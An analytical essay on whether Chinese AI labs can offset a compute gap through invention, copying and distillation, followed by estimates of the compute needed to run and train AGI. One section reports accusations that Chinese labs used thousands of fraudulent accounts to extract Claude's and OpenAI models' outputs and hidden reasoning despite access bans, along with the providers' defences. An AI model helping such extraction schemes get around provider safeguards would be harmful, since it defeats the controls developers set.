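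Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals. He argued that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in funding, because big labs use much of their compute to serve users and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, which is more than Safe Superintelligence had raised. Sutskever also had an interest in making his argument, because he had to persuade people that a small lab could win.

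Patel also pointed out that the Transformer didn't become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working as they gave it more compute. A lab with 50 promising ideas needs chips to find out which of them will do the same. Sutskever agreed about the history and conceded that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm. Chinese labs are mostly in that position, because they train sparse Transformers and improve them with reinforcement learning, much as the leaders apparently do. Sutskever's argument therefore supports the prospects of a small lab with a radically different approach more than those of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

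The large labs have also produced most of the important inventions. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. It admits that their researchers may not have needed much compute to invent these, and talent could be part of the explanation. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

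A lab that publishes its inventions also gives them to its rivals. GRPO and DeepSeek's compressed cache are as useful to American labs as to Chinese ones, and American labs publish fewer of their own methods. So even a major invention by an open-weight developer narrows the gap only until the leading labs adopt it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some inventions help large labs more than small ones, even when everyone has them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed techniques from a small modern model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the techniques they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared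 with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352x for an early Transformer at about 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical large training run in 2023. Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a rule that had led developers to make models too large and train them on too little text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the paper reconstructs.

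The results imply how much more a large lab gains. Compared with the LSTM, a modern Transformer's advantage grows by about 63% a year as training compute grows 4.1x a year. The advantage is therefore roughly proportional to compute raised to the power

ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35,

so a lab with ten times the compute gets 10^0.35, or about 2.2 times, the gain. If both labs replaced LSTMs with Transformers, a tenfold gap would become a 22-fold gap, measured by the compute that LSTMs would need to match their models.

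Chinese labs adopted the Transformer years ago, so this doesn't mean the present gap is wider than the chip counts suggest, but the next invention of that kind could widen it. Most of the later techniques in the experiments gave about the same saving at every model size. For mixture-of-experts designs, the paper took a constant saving of 2x from other studies. The improvements Chinese labs are known for may therefore leave the gap unchanged. The larger figures are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. If the largest model was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated by a factor of about 100,000.

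If some inventions work well only at large scale, small labs are also less likely to find them. An idea that would cut the compute needed for a large run by 100x may save almost none in a small test, and a lab that can run only small tests may discard it. Sutskever's examples are all ideas that survived, so they don't show how many good ones researchers gave up for lack of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the finding. Perhaps algorithms favour large scale because researchers expected ever larger computers and looked for methods that would use them well. As an extreme case, the paper supposes that

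capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose the leader has a T of 100 and the follower 10. If A rises from 10 to 50, the leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 5,000, while the follower's stays at 100, because it doesn't have the compute to use the better algorithms.

If researchers' expectations produced this bias, labs that can't get more chips might find methods with the opposite bias, which would pass the asymmetry test. The evidence from China is mixed. Zhipu's design for GLM-5.4 may be one such method. But DeepSeek adapted hyper-connections to keep them stable in large models, and Moonshot tripled the number of active parameters in its newest model as soon as it could.

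### Replacing chips with researchers

A Chinese lab can hire two or three junior researchers for what OpenAI pays one. Whether that makes up for fewer chips depends on how easily research labour can replace research compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of either by using more of the other. If it is close to 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

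Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the amount of compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant.

This gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, labs use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, so compute and employees are close substitutes.

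Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's main training run, because small tests may mislead them. It therefore counts experiments instead of FLOP:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute,

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

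The estimates point in opposite directions because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant price is that of a FLOP, labs shifted spending toward compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If that is the relevant price, labs kept paying for experiments because their researchers couldn't work without them.

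Suppose the leader and the follower have equally good researchers, the follower has a tenth of the research compute, and labour and compute have equal weight in the formula. With a σ of 2.58, the follower could match the leader's research with about 2.5 times as many researchers, which it could afford at Chinese salaries. With a σ of 1, it would need ten times as many researchers as the leader, and with a σ of 0, no number would be enough.

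The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second model. The first model's estimate is fragile too, because it fell to 0.89, just below the value that separates substitutes from complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

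Under the second model, a lab with a tenth of the leader's research compute and a tenth of its training compute can run as many experiments at the scale of its own models as the leader can at the scale of its models. It can therefore learn what works at its scale as quickly as the leader learns what works at a larger one. The shortage hurts most when the lab tries to build a model as large as the leader's.

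### Copying methods

Competitors often reproduce a breakthrough quickly once they know it is possible. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the end of 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of DeepMind's design had built RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reports that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

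Epoch also estimates that RoseTTAFold took only 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, but this estimate is uncertain. It is based on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilisation, and it implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip. The V100's matrix units can reach 125 trillion. If the team used those units at 30% utilisation, the total would be 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or twice as much as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold is therefore good evidence that academics could copy the method quickly, but not that they could do it with less compute.

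Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and other labs followed within months. Epoch has heard a rumour, which it finds plausible, that Anthropic reproduced the method in only about two weeks. These intervals start from the announcement, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier.

Copying can be vital to a follower and still do little to reduce the original gap, because the leader already has the method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about as much as a 10x increase in pre-training compute. If DeepSeek had failed to copy it, a tenfold gap would have become a hundredfold gap, so copying it only returned the gap to tenfold.

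It can narrow the gap by saving experiments. Suppose both labs use all their research compute on experiments and final training runs. The leader gives 10% to final runs, while the follower, which can skip many failed experiments, gives 20%. A tenfold gap in research compute then becomes

(10 × 0.10) ÷ (1 × 0.20) = 5,

a fivefold gap in final training runs. These shares are invented, and the real saving may be smaller, given how much MiniMax and Zhipu still spent on experiments.

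Some delay remains even if a follower learns exactly how a new model works on the day of its release. Epoch supposes that a new training run takes three months. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15x a year, they improve by

15^(3/12) ≈ 2x

during that time. Working out the details takes longer still.

Epoch doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders can copy followers too and researchers move in both directions. This argument is convincing for published techniques and individual experts, but less so for the knowledge that a goal is reachable, because a leader has nobody ahead to show it which projects will succeed. Economists' estimates suggest that firms do benefit from each other's research, but modestly. In one study that Epoch cites, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by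 10%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase, market value would rise to 1.6 to 2 times its original level. Because these figures are for market value, they indicate at most the rough size of the effect on training efficiency.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer writes or collects a large set of questions and tasks, has a strong "teacher" model answer them, and throws away answers that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains its own "student" model to predict the remaining answers, token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns the steps as well as the results. The developer can also use the teacher in other ways, such as to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

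Originally, distillation meant training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These contain more information than the chosen words, but outsiders usually can't see them. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that training on American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it repeatedly in training.

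In the best-documented case, DeepSeek used its own model, R1, as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI reports the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
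| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA score is even worse than it looks, because guessing among four answers would give 25%. A developer that tested only MATH would conclude that distillation can make a model much smaller with little loss of ability.

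The additional training took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. By the first formula for training compute, this took about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, less than a four-thousandth of V3's pre-training. But Alibaba had already trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for this student comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's pre-training. Distillation gave the student reasoning skills without a long programme of reinforcement learning, but it didn't replace pre-training.

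DeepSeek's R1 paper describes ordinary training on the text of the 800,000 examples, whereas Epoch describes the results as distillation in the original sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities. Outsiders normally get only text, so the results are more relevant to them than if the training had used probabilities. As a control, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. That model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% after distillation.

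Epoch also uses two weaker pieces of evidence to estimate the saving across many skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so 6x is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch infers from all this evidence that the saving is several-fold, but probably less than 10x.

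American labs can also distil their own models, as they have with the mini models, so part of the saving is available to both sides. Only the follower gains access to a teacher that it couldn't have built itself.

### The accusations and the defences

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around the ban. It said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning, while the other two had concentrated on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A later Anthropic report named seven Chinese labs. The September figures below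 come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
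| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in June and July |

Epoch assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that basis, MiniMax had collected about 130 billion tokens by February, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens. DeepSeek's millions of exchanges in July came months after V4 Pro, so they can't explain that model's performance. DeepSeek may have used other teachers or accounts that Anthropic missed, but the published figures are far too small to show that V4 Pro owed its quality to Claude.

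Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. DeepSeek and MiniMax don't appear to have answered the February accusations publicly. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that China's commerce ministry called similar American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. Fortune (2026) had already raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Training on a model's outputs is common, and the dispute is mainly about fake accounts, broken terms of service and attempts to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden.

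Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. But its accounts are detailed. It says it traced some requests to particular researchers and that other companies saw the same users on their own systems. These accounts are good evidence that large-scale collection took place, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the American agencies quantified distillation's contribution to Chinese AI.

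New defences may help answer that question. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company told reporters that its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But distillers may simply have switched to other companies' models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were looser. That report rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it. Earlier, on 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt, involving more than 15,000 users, to extract its models' hidden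 reasoning, and it linked the core of the group to people associated with Moonshot.

By late November, the defences seemed to be causing delays. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that better protection against distillation was one reason GLM-5.5 was late, and The Business Times reports that it slowed Moonshot too. These delays suggest that stolen outputs mattered to the models. But a licensing rule for overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and threatens further delays, so the two causes will be hard to separate in 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the defences to slow updates sooner, because updates rely on post-training. He expects the loss of rented chips to hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

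Distillation helps a follower catch up because the leader has already found the answers. Once the follower has caught up, it has no stronger model to learn from. A student model can surpass its teacher through further reinforcement learning or by combining what it learns from several teachers, but from then on its developer needs its own tasks, experiments and chips. Leaders can also keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers, so that outsiders can only distill older ones.

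### Whether large budgets lose their advantage

The arguments so far treat a tenfold gap as a permanent handicap. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will matter less and less, because each further increase in compute improves a model by a smaller amount. They start from a scaling law for the loss L, the prediction error on ordinary text, of a model trained with C FLOP:

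L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If the leader trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and the follower with 10²³, their losses differ by 0.087. If both train with 100 times as much, the difference falls to 0.043, even though the leader still uses ten times as much compute as the follower.

The paper's main example is more extreme. One developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader starts at the same level and increases its spending about 3.6x a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year). At first the leader pulls away, but the difference in loss peaks after

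ln[ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) ÷ ln(1.4 × 2.8)] ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

and then shrinks. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after nine or ten years. Chinese labs increase their spending every year, so if the argument holds for someone with a fixed $1,000, it should hold easily for them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which has the same lead author and appeared months later, weakens one of these assumptions. If algorithmic gains grow with scale, the small developer doesn't get 2.8x a year. The later paper finds that total gains at small scale were less than 100x between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5x a year. With 1.5x for the small developer and 2.8x for the leader, the peak comes after 4.3 years, and the difference in loss at the peak is almost twice as large.

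A follower can stay seven months behind while the difference in loss shrinks, so a constant lag in months doesn't contradict the argument. The better test is whether the difference in capability has shrunk. Little difference is left on easy tasks, as V4 Pro's scores on public mathematics tests and the votes on Arena show. But large differences remained on harder tasks in 2026. V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 at hacking, and open-weight models were no closer to the leaders on the ECI than in late 2025. Tang Jie of Zhipu has also said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

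*Meek Models* allows for some of this. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, they seem almost equal on single questions, but on a 50-step task the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 22%. The paper also expresses doubt that its model applies to competitive settings, where a small advantage can decide who wins, or to reinforcement learning, which teaches models things that aren't in human text. Hacking is competitive, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

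Their own data were also mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price per token, performance was quickly approaching that of the best models. Among models of similar size, the closest substitute they had for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to expect cheap models to become adequate for most ordinary work, but not a good reason to expect a lab with a tenth of the compute to match the leaders on long or competitive tasks.

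### How much of a tenfold gap each route covers

Invention probably doesn't make up for any of the compute gap on average. A lucky discovery could put a small lab ahead for a few months, but the leaders run more experiments, can adopt anything the small lab publishes, and may gain more from the most important inventions. Copying methods might be equivalent to having 1.5x to 2x as much compute, mainly because it saves experiments. Distillation seems to help more, perhaps by 2x to 4x. The Institute for Progress calculates that it roughly halves the lead from a 16x compute advantage. Halving the lead in months corresponds to taking the square root of the compute ratio, so distillation would be equivalent to about 4x as much compute, which is consistent with Epoch's "several-fold".

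Multiplying the estimates for copying and distillation gives 3x to 8x, but they overlap, since a student learns some of the leader's methods from its answers. The measured lag suggests a total near the lower end. A lag of 6.5 months corresponds to an effective gap of 4.3x if the leaders' effective compute grows 15x a year, or 6.3x if it grows 30x. 80,000 Hours puts the actual American advantage at about 16x, so all the routes together would be worth

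16 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 2.5x to 16 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 3.7x.

At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute has the effect of a gap of about three- or fourfold, which corresponds to a lag of four to five months. Labs that lost access to strong teacher models would lose much of this benefit. With effective compute growing 15x a year, losing distillation would add about three months to the lag if distillation contributed a factor of 2 to the total, and almost five months if it contributed a factor of 3.

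## Estimating how much compute AGI would need

A lab a few months behind the leaders could still build AGI soon after them if it has enough compute. Nobody can directly measure how much AGI would need yet, so researchers infer it from the human brain or from how existing models improve. They need separate estimates for running a finished system, measured in FLOP per second, and for training it, measured in total FLOP.

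### Running one system

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk, wanted to know how much computing power would match the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task the brain can do. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing one. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

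The mechanistic method, on which he relies most, counts signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. A simple model of what one spike does at one synapse takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated. The range is therefore

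10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

to

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

A computer also has to work out when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, this adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which hardly changes the range. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed for learning plausibly fits within that range too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add little, since they are generally slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

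The functional method starts from a part of the brain that software can partly imitate. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise ten pictures a second, and the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to keep up. Carlsmith assumes in his middle case that fully matching people would take 100 times as much compute, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls his estimates of 100 times and 1% "very made-up".

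The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may do useful work without erasing bits the way a computer does. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and Carlsmith reports its results without checking them.

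| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from a simple model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, is more likely than not enough for the task, and he puts the chance that it requires more than 10²¹ below 10%. 10¹⁵ is the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and he found the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. A lower figure might be enough because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a computer may not have to model each one, and because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch to make it more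 efficient. In support of a higher figure, one very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ for the whole brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and counts 1 FLOP for each. He also thinks imitating neurons is wasteful, just as a laptop takes far longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. Software that used the brain's learning methods directly might need 100 times less compute, so he regards 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit.

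Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such computer could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate is for after researchers have spent a few years making the method efficient, so the first AGI could need much more compute.

Memory and data movement may become limits before arithmetic does. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, whereas brain activity is sparse. Suppose each of 10¹⁴ spikes per second makes the card fetch one byte. The 4090 can move only 10¹² bytes per second, so it would run a hundred times too slowly, although its arithmetic units are almost fast enough.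 Storage could be a bigger problem. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain-sized network, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connections and had to regenerate them at every step.

Byrnes replies that the brain holds much less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first put the limit at about 10 gigabytes, which a 4090 could read 100 times per second. In 2024, he raised it to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities. Running one AGI could take a single chip or more than a thousand, depending on who is right about memory.

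### Training: Cotra's biological anchors

The compute needed to train AGI is much more uncertain than the compute needed to run it. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that training an AI would take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year.

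Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to narrow this down in a 2020 draft report. She estimated the compute needed for "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her method. She first asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford it. For the first step, she used several biological anchors, each a different estimate of how much computation it took to "train" the human brain.

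The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes while growing up. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek used more than three times as much compute to pre-train V3, so this is clearly too little for current methods. Cotra raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart. She compared examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, and estimated that this inefficiency would multiply the compute needed by about 300 (2.5 orders of magnitude), which alone would raise the total to 3 × 10²⁶.

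David Schneider-Joseph points out in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI methods of 2020 and would have given much the same penalty twenty years earlier or later. This is a serious problem because Cotra then lowers the requirement for every year of progress after 2020. If methods improve 3x a year, moving the starting date by five years changes the requirement by a factor of 243.

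For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much computation as the brain in each subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words. She took the number of parameters from the usual ratio in existing networks, and the number of training samples mainly from scaling laws. Training then takes

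FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples.

The second term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be the length of a sentence if the task is answering a question about that sentence, but it could be months or years if the task is running a company. Cotra used short horizons of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, medium ones of up to a million (12 days) and long ones of up to a billion (32 years). She considered the choice among them her largest source of uncertainty.

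The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, which is under a billion. Cotra used long horizons for this anchor because training under it resembles evolution, where feedback comes only from whole lifetimes.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons are 600 million years old (2 × 10¹⁶ seconds), her total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP implies 5,000 FLOP per second for each animal, which is reasonable for a worm with several thousand synapses. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the same anchor.

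An estimate based on evolution may be too low to serve as an upper limit on the compute AGI would need, though some readers treat it as one because evolution produced intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* notes that an artificial evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could take more compute than their brains. Cotra thought the brains would probably take most of the compute but was not confident.

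| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | | 10% | 100% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to be right. The running total of the weights passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so her overall median is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A weighted average of the FLOP figures would instead be 10⁴⁰, almost all of it from an anchor with a tenth of the weight.

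### From a requirement to a date

Better methods reduce the requirement each year. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years. With a halving time of three years,

requirement in year t = 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 2^((t − 2020)/3),

which falls to 3 × 10³¹ by 2050. She also limited the total reduction, for example to 1,000x for the genome anchor.

Developers can meanwhile afford larger runs. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest run to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After 2025, effective compute would therefore grow by

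2^(1/3) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.4

times a year, or 2.6 times if methods improved at the faster rate.

A simplified calculation comes close to the date she found. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so 3 × 10³⁴ was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. At 2.5x a year, closing that gap takes

11.5 ÷ log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 29 years,

which points to 2049. Cotra's full model gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and a chance of about 8% before 2030. When she posted the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numbers as "very much in flux".

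Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended the framework in 2023. In his model, AI speeds up its own improvement as it takes over more research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that he derived the training requirement in the same way as Cotra. His central figure for AI that can do all cognitive work is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, about 30 times Cotra's median. He assumed that automating 20% of that work would take about 10³² FLOP. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years between these two points and a median date of 2045 for AGI. Effective compute has to grow about 13x a year to rise 10,000-fold in 3.6 years. At 2.5x a year, the same rise would take ten years. Davidson's date is earlier than Cotra's, despite his higher requirement, because he expects AI to accelerate progress from 20% automation to AGI.

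### How the inputs held up

Effective compute grew much faster than either of them expected. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, found growth of about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in Davidson's model. Largely for this reason, the model's date for full automation moved from around 2040 to around 2030. Alexander uses a growth rate of 10.7x, made up of 3.6x from more compute and 3.0x from better algorithms. The simplified calculation shows how much the faster rate changes the date for each anchor:

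| Anchor | Year reached at 2.5x | Year reached at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

The dates in the right-hand column are calculated without limits on money, chips or electricity, so the later ones are far too optimistic. But they show that the choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast, since they span only 12 years, compared with 32 in the first column.

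Grok 4 provides a partial test of the lifetime anchor. Its training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods after adjusting for five years of 3x annual efficiency gains. That is ten times the anchor's median, but Grok 4 did not transform the economy.

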